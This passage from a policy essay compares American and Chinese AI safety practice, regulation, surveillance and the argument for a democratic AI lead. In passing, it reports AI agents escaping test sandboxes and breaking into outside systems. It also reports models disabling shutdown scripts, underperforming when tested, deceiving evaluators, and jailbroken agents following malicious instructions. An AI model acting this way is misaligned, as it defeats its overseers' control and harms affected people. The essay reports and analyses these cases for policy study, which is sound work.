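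Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety towards speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Perfect trust between Washington and Beijing would remove neither of these commercial pressures, but companies could no longer justify giving in to them by telling regulators that any delay would hand victory to the other country.

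### Whether China is racing at all

Both illustrations also assume that China has the same goal. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the American story of an AGI race powerful but misleading, which fits Kyle Chan's view that China mainly wants practical uses. The difference in spending is at least consistent with this. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, four American companies had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone. However, China's lack of chips would limit its spending whatever its aims.

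Exceptions such as Alibaba and DeepSeek matter because one determined company could be enough for a race. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese interest in AI that improves itself, which many Americans expect to decide the race, but says China is not close by current assessments. A country can also put pressure on the leader without aiming for AGI. If Chinese companies improve their models only to sell better factory software, they still narrow the gap. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a narrower gap leaves the leader less room for safety.

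If the United States races because it wrongly believes that China is racing, its payoff in the first illustration is 3, when it could have had 4 by not racing. China's payoff is 1, and its best reply is to start racing, which would raise its payoff to 2. The American belief that China was racing would then become true.

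## What each country's conduct shows

These models take each side's estimate of the danger as given. Some of those estimates can be tested against the two countries' records, if the same questions are asked about both: what developers test and publish, which rules bind them, what has gone wrong, how each state uses AI for surveillance and war, and who may use each country's models. A clear answer could be a symmetry-breaker, meaning evidence that both sides could check and that favors one side's claim to be safer.

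### What developers test and publish

The leading American companies tell the public more about the dangers of their models than Chinese companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish long reports on their main models, including results of tests for hacking, help with biological weapons and attempts to deceive the testers. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns about AI risk, grades companies on such practices in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The three Chinese companies in the index, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba, got a D or lower, but so did the American companies xAI and Meta. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

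These grades partly measure how much companies disclose. When the institute gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades in July 2025, it cautioned that its index rewards sharing information, which is less customary among Chinese companies. It added that Chinese companies have less need for voluntary policies because the state already regulates them. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would get a poor grade, though a foreign government would have no reason to give it credit for tests it had never seen.

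The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Britain's AI Security Institute also test models for dangerous abilities. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they described as China's counterpart to these bodies. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and shows few signs of testing models itself. Some of its members do run tests, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the state-linked research academy CAICT. These tests check for anything from text that damages China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but outsiders often can't judge how good they are.

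CnAISDA's leading figures include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computing, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Singer and colleagues think the experts behind it are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backs them mostly because it wants a place in international discussions. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that the new world AI organisation in Shanghai will replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. China would still lack a national body that publishes independent tests of its strongest models, since the new organisation plans to focus on helping developing countries.

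Foreigners have been able to test most leading Chinese models themselves because the models are open-weight. In September 2025 NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded malware and stole login details. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests and the American models with 8 percent.

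A Chinese reader may distrust these figures, since NIST is part of the department that enforces American export controls. But a laboratory in Shanghai or Zurich could download the DeepSeek model and repeat the tests, so the figures are about as close as the record comes to showing that one side is safer. They favour the American companies on misuse, at least for models of that date. They provide little evidence about loss of control, and none about models that DeepSeek has released since.

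Refusals also matter less for an open model, because a criminal can retrain it to stop refusing. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall sees the growing popularity of Chinese models as a sign of the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. The American result protects the public only as long as criminals cannot get an equally capable open model, from China or anywhere else.

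### Rules that bind developers

China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess and register generative AI services that could influence Chinese public opinion. Under a 2024 standard, they test each model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The first kind of risk listed is content that violates "core socialist values", so a model could pass largely by censoring content effectively. An earlier draft mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but the drafters removed the reference.

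The rules have since widened. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls them the most extensive and detailed in the world, and says Chinese regulators have used tools built for censorship to label AI-generated content and restrict companion chatbots. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator and other departments issued guidelines on AI agents, which act for a user with little supervision. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026), developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. China's standards let developers commission an outside assessment, but China has not proposed anything like the outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside companies.

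Chinese thinking about loss of control appears most fully in a series of documents from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. In its first framework, in 2024, the committee said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the second version about loss of control and the abuse of open models. In *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September in Chinese and English, the committee now says that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its pace and direction will escape human control. It also lists models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or get around security to finish a task.

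The committee is unusually even-handed about open and closed models. It says outsiders have trouble auditing the safeguards of closed models, but concedes that users can strip the safeguards from open ones, which Chinese newspapers rarely mention. Yet in the same text it makes innovation and development the "first priority", within a few lines of promising to give development and safety equal weight.

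Framework 3.0 is also only guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!", 2026) that regulators can still use it to judge companies. This is plausible in China, where ignoring an official hint is risky for a company. The claim would be easier to verify if the regulator published its model test results, but it publishes only the names of the services that have passed.

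The United States has no comparable national law. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Some of these rules may not last, because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

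Which country has the stronger rules therefore depends on the danger. China is ahead in giving a national regulator the power to keep unsafe services from the public. American state laws deal more directly with catastrophe, but they mostly require companies to publish their own plans and follow them. Neither country limits how capable a model may become. Thorbecke (2026) reasonably concludes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that American legislators can no longer use China as an excuse for doing nothing, because China already regulates AI heavily. Some American supporters of the democratic-lead argument also want AI regulation, so this criticism applies more to their government than to them.

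### Why counting incidents misleads

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that their AI systems had broken into real outside computers, in several cases during tests that should have kept them isolated. Chinese newspapers have made good use of these admissions. The best-known Chinese case involves a single model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which escaped from a British government environment for testing hacking skills, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The American security firm Frontier Security, not Moonshot, reported the escape.

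The number of known AI incidents depends on how many become public as well as how many happen, so China's lower count doesn't show that its AI is better behaved. Suppose, purely for illustration, that American companies have 20 serious incidents and 80 percent become public, while Chinese companies have 40 and 5 percent become public. The known totals would be 16 and 2, and China would look eight times as safe despite having had twice as many incidents.

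A proper rate would also need to account for use, because a company that runs a million agents on difficult tasks will have more incidents than one that runs a thousand on easy ones. No company in either country publishes enough about its agents for outsiders to calculate incidents per task.

The short Chinese list has at least three possible explanations. Chinese developers may be more careful, their models may be too weak to cause as much trouble, or the developers may keep quiet about problems. There is some evidence for the second explanation. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, and the top American models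 averaged 76.2 percent, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

Two weeks after that assessment, news broke that the same model, Kimi K3, had escaped from its testing environment. It was evidently capable enough to get out of at least one badly secured environment. A model's limited abilities therefore offer only partial protection, because a model that can't attack a well-defended bank may still do damage in a small hospital.

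Many people in the Chinese industry accept the explanation from weakness. For *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic"), Lin (2026) interviewed Chinese engineers and AI safety specialists soon after Amodei's September essay. They said they knew about the existential risks but regarded loss of control as an American problem for now, and they were much more concerned with catching up. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, asked whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the risks that worried Americans. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel those risks too, though he acknowledged the need for balance.

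These remarks weaken version 3, the claim that Chinese leadership makes AI safer. If Chinese models cause less trouble because they are behind, the advantage will shrink as they catch up, and a China in the lead would have the problems that American companies have now. Lin's interviews are not a representative sample, but her sources had no obvious reason to tell a foreign journalist that their models were inferior. The remarks also give some support to Amodei's fear that Chinese projects would run risks to catch up, but they do not show that those projects would be more reckless than the American companies, which knew about the same risks and continued anyway.

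Some Chinese developers are more worried. Thorbecke reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, co-wrote a recent paper warning that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". She adds that Chinese companies are putting far more resources into agents, and that Chinese people with no technical training have been eager to try them. She expects Chinese systems to show worrying behaviour eventually. By December, she thought the Chinese industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

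Silence is the hardest explanation to test, because successful silence leaves no evidence. But bad news gets out differently in the two countries. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have told journalists that they fear their companies' unreleased models are too dangerous to launch. A Chinese software entrepreneur would discuss the subject with Lin only anonymously because it was so sensitive. American companies also have reasons to withhold information, especially before they sell shares to the public. But an American company that hides an incident is more likely than a Chinese one to be exposed by an employee, a customer or a newspaper.

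Even China's standard-setters seem to depend on foreigners publishing how their AI models misbehave. TC260's Framework 3.0 illustrates unexpected behaviour with industry reports of "individual models" that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, or broke into real systems to improve a score. The committee names no country or company, but the examples closely match cases that American researchers and companies had published. If American developers stopped publishing, Chinese regulators would know less about the dangers of their own industry's models.

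Researchers could test whether a model breaks fewer rules because it is more careful or because it is less capable by comparing models of equal ability. They would give Kimi K3 and an older American model with a similar hacking score the same tasks in the same controlled environment, and count how often each broke the rules. A large difference would be hard to attribute to skill. This should be feasible with open Chinese models, though the American companies would have to give access to their older ones. Until someone runs this test, the incident record cannot support either side's claim to have the safer AI.

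### Surveillance and war

The evidence is much clearer on domestic surveillance. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app used by the police in Xinjiang and found that officers were to report people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. In documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year, officials in Xinjiang recorded that the system behind the app had picked out 24,412 "suspicious" people in the south of the region in one week of June 2017. They sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which they called "education and training".

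The American government also watches its own people. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful and Congress ended it. Newspapers, judges and legislators were able to check the government, which Anthropic says nobody in China can do, but only after a leak and several years of secret collection. The United States has a far better record than China on the danger that a state will use AI against its own citizens.

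The United States' advantage over China on surveillance is smaller for people outside both countries. American law protects foreigners abroad far less than it protects Americans, and the National Security Agency tapped the phone of Angela Merkel when she was Germany's chancellor. Chinese hackers have broken into American telephone companies and read officials' messages. A Brazilian who fears foreign spying can reasonably distrust both governments, and American court rulings about Americans' phone records will not reassure her much.

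An American company can also refuse its own military, within limits. In the dispute that began before the strike on Iran, Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and it sued when the government retaliated. However, the Pentagon had other suppliers, and Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, says that the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". No Chinese AI company has publicly refused the People's Liberation Army in the way that Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

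The Chinese complaint about American conduct is strongest on war, though this is also where the comparison between the two countries is weakest. American forces have used AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran, while China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Someone who judges states by how many countries they have recently attacked will find China safer. But how the Chinese military would use AI in a war is unknown, and its purchases and journals suggest that it wants much the same capabilities as the American military.

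Written commitments do little to settle whether AI would be safer under Chinese leadership. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves open how much judgment is appropriate. In 2018 China told the United Nations that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them by five features, including that nobody could switch them off once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

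Fifty-eight countries have endorsed an American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI (Brundage and Werner, 2025, *America First Meets Safety First*), but China has not. When 35 countries signed a similar declaration in Spain in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed. On paper, the American record is somewhat better up to 2025, and the two governments have looked more alike since then.

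### Who may use the models

Until the autumn of 2026, China had the better record on access for foreigners. Its companies gave their best models away, whereas the US government had briefly barred all foreigners from using two of Anthropic's. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes a speaker from a partner country who said it was "too early to tell" how such decisions would affect America's hope of having its technology used around the world. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* points out that users of a downloaded model also keep their data, while users of a closed model must send theirs to the company that runs it.

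After escaped OpenAI agents broke into its systems in July, the model-sharing company Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because the more restricted American models had proved less useful for the work. The Straits Times reports this alongside a warning from China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, that Anthropic's Mythos and a hacking model from OpenAI could threaten China's critical infrastructure. His fear is reasonable, and so is the American fear of what hackers could do with an open model as strong as Mythos.

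On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

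These measures are milder than the American ban in June and much milder than the American chip controls, but they are still awkward for Beijing. A month earlier, in Framework 3.0, TC260 had listed export controls by "individual countries" as a danger to the AI supply chain and accused those countries of malice. China now gives the same reason for its own measures as American officials give for theirs, that dangerous technology could fall into the wrong hands. A Chinese official who accepts this reason from his own ministry but calls it a pretext when Washington gives it is applying a double standard.

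The draft would also let Beijing decide which future Chinese models foreigners may run for themselves. Hu Dingkun boasted in July that China had never barred any country from its models, but that policy could change. How China uses the final rules will be better evidence of its intentions than its openness while it was behind, when it had every reason to be generous. If it withholds a model that is good at hacking while still sharing ordinary ones, that would suggest caution. If it withholds its best commercial models from countries that quarrel with it over Taiwan, its complaints about American hegemony will apply to China too.

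*AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (Caixin Global, 2026) describes a joint report in which three American agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of using millions of requests to extract the abilities of American models. The Chinese government calls the charge groundless. If the charge is true, it is evidence that these companies don't respect other people's rules. But American developers don't have a clean record on taking other people's work either. They trained their models on books without the writers' agreement, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case.

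### Overlapping documents and "safety in parallel"

The two governments often describe the risks of AI in similar terms. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on models. They labeled 430 passages by risk or governance method, then graded how far the two countries agreed on each risk or method.

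They found strong agreement about the risks of unreliable systems and of users not being told enough about how a system works. They found moderate agreement about bias, weak cybersecurity, models that nobody can interpret, and dangerous abilities such as help with weapons. Privacy was the only major risk with weak agreement. The two countries agreed less on what to do. Both wanted to use AI to improve safety and to consult a range of experts and companies. They agreed moderately on testing, outside audits and licensing, but only weakly on liability and on what developers should disclose.

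Similar terms can refer to different concerns. CAICT tested whether models would give out information on hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. The Americans asked whether AI would make it easier to build a weapon than it already was with the internet. Siddiqui and colleagues also found much more American than Chinese discussion of AI that copies itself or evades human control.

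The study describes policy as of April 2024, and both countries have changed since. American executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the most important of them was the Biden order that Trump later revoked. China has meanwhile published three frameworks that discuss loss of control, so Beijing may now be writing more than Washington about a danger that Washington once stressed. The grades also rest on judgement. Two researchers graded each case separately and then settled their differences by discussion, without formally measuring how often they had agreed. Shared vocabulary also does not prove shared practice, since a government can define reliability well and never enforce the definition.

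Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel" as a way to learn more about practice without waiting for a treaty. Each country would keep competing but reduce the risks of its own AI out of self-interest, whatever the other did. Officials and scientists would meet to share warnings about new threats and methods of testing for them. He says Americans have more experience with frontier safety research, while Chinese regulators have more experience running a registration and testing system.

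Some safety methods also make a model more capable, so sharing them could help a rival. Sheehan proposes weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. In practice nobody can measure safety that precisely, and two suspicious governments may disagree about whether a technique should be shared. He suggests that they discuss general approaches to testing instead when the technical details are too risky to share.

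Sheehan does not expect the meetings to create trust. Americans could not take a Chinese official's word that his country was testing for some danger, but they could ask detailed questions to find out whether he understood the danger and had thought about how to test for it. Without such contact, Sheehan argues, leaders on each side will assume that the other has abandoned safety to win. The meetings address the mistake behind a perceptual dilemma and require less of both governments than inspections or a hotline for AI accidents would. Beijing declined to answer when the Pentagon tried to call about a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, and even a hotline that was answered would help only after something had gone wrong.

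Sheehan insists that the United States should not loosen its chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures, because half-hearted measures taken as a concession would not work. Chinese participants may refuse to separate safety from chip controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Lin that Amodei's plan looks hypocritical from China because he supports those controls. Sheehan's scheme avoids part of this objection because it doesn't require China to slow down.

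He admits that his approach may not be enough. Talks can reveal whether the other side understands a danger, but the engineers Lin interviewed understood the risk of losing control of AI well enough and still put catching up first. American companies understand it at least as well and are still building stronger models.

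## Whether the Chinese belief weakens the case for a democratic lead

An American can accept that many people in China sincerely fear American AI and still want the United States to stay ahead, since a sincere fear can be mistaken. But the Chinese belief could give Americans a reason to doubt that their own lead would be safer. Even if Americans are right that it would be, the belief could make the lead more dangerous to pursue, because governments also act on mistaken fears.

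### The argument in four premises

Anthropic's *2028* and the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, don't number their premises, but they depend on these four:

P1: A lead in frontier AI matters greatly.

P2: The leader's character decides how safe the outcome is.

P3: The United States and its allies would be safer leaders than China.

P4: They can seek the lead without losing that safety.

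Amodei defends P1 in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He suggests that a country with powerful AI could have as large an advantage over one three years behind as Second World War marines would have had over medieval swordsmen. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he wrote that the advantage might last, because AI systems can help to build better ones. He called a world in which only the United States and its allies have the most powerful systems "unipolar", and one in which China has them too "bipolar". He didn't expect a bipolar world to stay balanced, because China could put more talent and money into military uses and already has a huge industrial base. So for Amodei, a world in which no single country dominates, as version 2 of the Chinese claim proposes, would not be a safe alternative.

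Anthropic is more cautious about P1 in its paper. It describes a continuing contest with no finish line, over who has the best models, who uses them most at home, who sells them to the rest of the world and whose politics survives the upheaval.

Amodei supports P2 in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by ranking the actors he fears might use AI to seize or entrench power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because it combines strong AI with autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second, ahead of other autocracies with large data centres and of AI companies such as his own. His version of P3 is therefore comparative and does not claim that American power is safe. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

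P4 receives the least attention. Anthropic supports it mainly by arguing that a wide lead is safer than a narrow one, because companies with a rival close behind would rush. But Futurism quotes Amodei admitting that building AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead of autocracies.

A Chinese version of the argument would run as follows:

| | Democratic-lead argument | Chinese version |
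|---|---|---|
| P1 | A lead could bring lasting military and economic power | A country that falls behind may never recover |
| P2 | An autocracy would use AI to repress and coerce | A hegemon would use AI to dominate and make war |
| P3 | Elections, courts and a free press restrain democracies | China does not seek hegemony, and its state keeps AI controllable |
| P4 | A wide lead leaves time for caution | China can develop AI quickly and steadily at once |

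The right-hand column combines Hu Xiaofeng's fear of falling behind in war, Huang Ping's contrast between hegemonic and kingly rule, Lu Chuanying's praise of China's "controllability" and Xi Jinping's image of a horse that gallops with both speed and stability. No Chinese writer discussed so far asserts all of it, so an American who argues against the whole column is not answering the position of any one of them.

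The argument in each column also depends on all four premises. Someone who is 80 percent sure of P1, and 80 percent sure of each later premise supposing the earlier ones are true, should be only about 41 percent sure that all four are true. The policy could still be right, because a Chinese lead might be bad enough to justify precautions on less than even odds, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But if P4 is false, seeking the lead adds to the danger it was supposed to reduce, whereas insuring a house doesn't make a fire more likely.

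### What disagreement does to confidence

Suppose each side is equally sure of its own P3. Philosophers use a simple case to think about such disagreements. In a 2007 article, David Christensen imagined two friends with equally good records at dividing restaurant bills in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, and each should take the other's answer about as seriously as her own.

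Adam Elga defended a general rule of this kind in the same year. Suppose you estimate, before working out a question, how likely you are to be right if you and another person disagree about it. Under Elga's rule, that estimate should be your confidence in your answer once you do disagree. For friends with equal track records, it is one half. Christensen adds that you can't use the disputed reasoning to justify trusting the other person's judgment less. On this view, an American can't dismiss a Chinese scholar's judgment of American power merely because the scholar rejects P3, and a Chinese official can't dismiss an American's judgment merely because the American accepts it.

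Friends dividing a bill, though, agree about arithmetic and know each other's track records. Elga saw that political disagreements rarely meet these conditions. In his example, two people disagree about abortion and about many connected moral and factual questions. Neither regards the other as equally reliable on the subject, so his rule does not require them to give both views equal weight. Americans and Chinese people who disagree about P3 usually also disagree about Xinjiang, Taiwan, the Iraq war and the purpose of elections. If they set those disagreements aside, they have little basis for rating each other's judgment.

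Thomas Kelly raises a different objection, that splitting the difference neglects the evidence the two people started with. Suppose two auditors have the same documents, which make fraud 80 percent likely. One reads them well and says 80 percent, while the other misreads them and says 20. If both move to 50, they give the misreading as much weight as the good reading. Kelly thinks that disagreement with a competent colleague is some reason for doubt, but that what a person should believe still depends partly on what the evidence supports. Two opposed beliefs can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust even if they are held with equal confidence.

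This helps the argument for a democratic lead only if its supporters are like the good auditor. The bad auditor also thinks he has read the documents well, so an official in either capital can believe that Kelly's reply applies to him.

A better test of a belief's value as evidence is whether people would hold it even if it were false. Chinese scholars cannot safely publish the view that the Party's control makes AI dangerous, so their rejection of P3 is only weak evidence against it. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer is 75 percent sure of P3 and thinks Chinese writers would publicly reject it 95 percent of the time if it were true and 98 percent of the time if it were false. Learning that they reject it should lower her confidence only to about 74 percent. Suppose instead that the critics are engineers in neutral countries who can publish what they like, and who would reject P3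 20 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. Their rejection should lower her confidence from 75 percent to 50 percent.

American confidence also counts for less under the same test, given the national bias that Morton Deutsch described and the pressure in Washington to sound tough on China. If most Americans would accept P3 whether or not it was true, their agreement adds little to the case for it. The observer should set aside opinion in both countries and look at how each one behaves.

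The disagreement is also narrower than "mirror image" suggests. Chinese writers often say that American dominance is dangerous, but they rarely say that a Chinese lead would be safer. An American can accept much of the first claim and still believe P3, which is only the claim that China would be worse.

### Evidence that both sides could check

People who argue that one country's claim to lead is stronger than the other's usually point to elections, courts, a free press, the treatment of dissent and conduct abroad. Some of the facts are undisputed. Americans can vote out a president who misuses AI, but Chinese citizens cannot vote out Xi, and in 2018 their legislature removed the limit on his terms as president by 2,958 votes to two. In 2016 Xi told the main state media that they must bear the Party's surname, meaning that they belong to the Party. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then China's most senior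 judge, told courts to resist the Western idea of judicial independence.

Chinese officials therefore mostly answer that these checks matter less than Americans think. A 2021 government white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*, describes a "whole-process people's democracy" in which officials consult the public continuously and people judge the system by its results. Xi has said that a country is not a true democracy if its people wake up only to vote and go dormant afterwards. This argument has some force as criticism of American politics, since donors and lobbyists have great influence between elections. But it is a weak reply to P3 because consultation, though it may make a good government better informed, doesn't give anyone the power to stop a bad one.

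The American advantage here is real, but powerful AI could reduce it. Amodei observes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some democratic safeguards are already eroding, and that AI tools need so few people to operate them that a democratic government could get around the rest. For example, an army of drones would not refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers might. He thinks the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the constitution, and that AI would make it practical to search them all for signs of disloyalty. In his later essay, Amodei proposes remedies such as banning autonomous weapons from domestic use and giving courts or a legal panel an off switch. P3 would be stronger if Congress had enacted them, because part of the claim that American AI is safer currently depends on laws that Americans might pass.

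A free press and tolerance of dissent also help a country discover its mistakes. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because journalists report hunger and governments fear the voters. In China, tens of millions of people starved between 1959 and 1961 while local officials reported false harvest figures. In a more recent case, closer to an AI accident, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness, in January 2020. He died of Covid-19 the following month, and the authorities withdrew the reprimand only in March.

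An AI developer with alarming test results has much in common with Li, but an American developer has more ways to speak out. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. No researcher at a leading Chinese company has done anything comparable.

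Chinese officials reply that their country contained the virus for almost three years while more than a million Americans died. That is a fair point about competence, and Sen's work with Jean Drèze supports a similar one. They calculated that in ordinary years democratic India let far more people die of everyday hunger and disease than China did. A free press is good at exposing sudden disasters but less effective at ending familiar ones. Exposure also helps only if there is time to correct the mistake. A famine lasts for months, but an AI system that escapes control might do irreversible harm before anyone has reported it.

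The Chinese answer is strongest on conduct abroad. Current Affairs, an American left-wing magazine, attacks Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while supplying what it calls the world's most lethal military. Political scientists have found that democracies rarely fight one another, but the evidence that they fight less often overall is much weaker. The first finding may reassure Canada, but it gives no reassurance to China, which is not a democracy, and the United States has attacked several autocracies since 2001.

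P3 is therefore well supported for repression at home, moderately supported for the discovery of accidents, and unsettled for war. Given the same facts, an Iranian who has lived through American air strikes and a Uyghur with relatives in a Xinjiang camp could reasonably rank the two powers differently.

Loss of control raises a problem for P2 as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, points out that a state might win the race and then lose control of the AI it had built. The AI would then hold the dominant position, and the winner's constitution would matter very little. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) note that people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest generally also expect that country to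 be able to control the superintelligence. If they are wrong about control, a country's character matters only if it makes its developers more careful beforehand.

### Why Beijing would not settle for second place

Even if P3 is true of every danger, P4 could still be false, because China's actions affect how safely the United States can get or keep a lead. If China's leaders think that American dominance would be a disaster, they have reason to hurry, steal, sabotage or take fewer precautions. That fear can do harm even if it is unjustified, as in the models of racing.

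People who hold the Chinese belief would naturally ask what coming second to the democracies would mean for China. Amodei describes a coalition of democracies that share chips, defend one another and deny chips to adversaries. Over time, this would increase both the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out. He would ideally like the whole world to join, so China could in principle become a member, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression. He has also said that he wants China to share in AI's medical and scientific benefits, and wants only to prevent it from gaining military dominance.

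Other passages are less reassuring. In the 2024 essay that first set out the plan, Amodei wanted adversaries to end up better off if they "give up competing with democracies". *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* draws attention to a further step, using AI to defeat censorship in autocracies and so help democratise them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and raises the possibility that autocracy is unacceptable as a form of government once powerful AI exists. Many people outside China, and some inside it, would welcome the end of one-party rule. But a Politburo member could reasonably conclude from these essays that the Party might lose power if China came second.

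The names given to the strategy do not help the case for a democratic lead. *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark's 2024 attack on the strategy, reports that Amodei and RAND call it the "entente" while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Chinese writers have been calling it hegemony for years.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a gentler bargain in 2024, which Amadori and colleagues quote. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on who may build such systems. But if Americans want the lead because they consider an AI-equipped Communist Party intolerable, Chinese leaders will wonder why the United States would honor its guarantee after winning. Political scientists call this a commitment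 problem. A state that will soon be much stronger cannot easily bind itself to a promise it makes today, so its rival may prefer to act while it still can.

Paul Triolo, an American analyst of Chinese technology policy, describes how that might happen in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). He expects neither country would let the other reach artificial general intelligence first without responding. As companies got close, nobody would be sure how close they were, and either government might consider a cyberattack or a physical strike on the other's data centres. The most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. If Beijing believed American companies were using them to approach a decisive advantage, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. Triolo also recalls that in 2017 Amodei himself warned that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety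 catastrophes".

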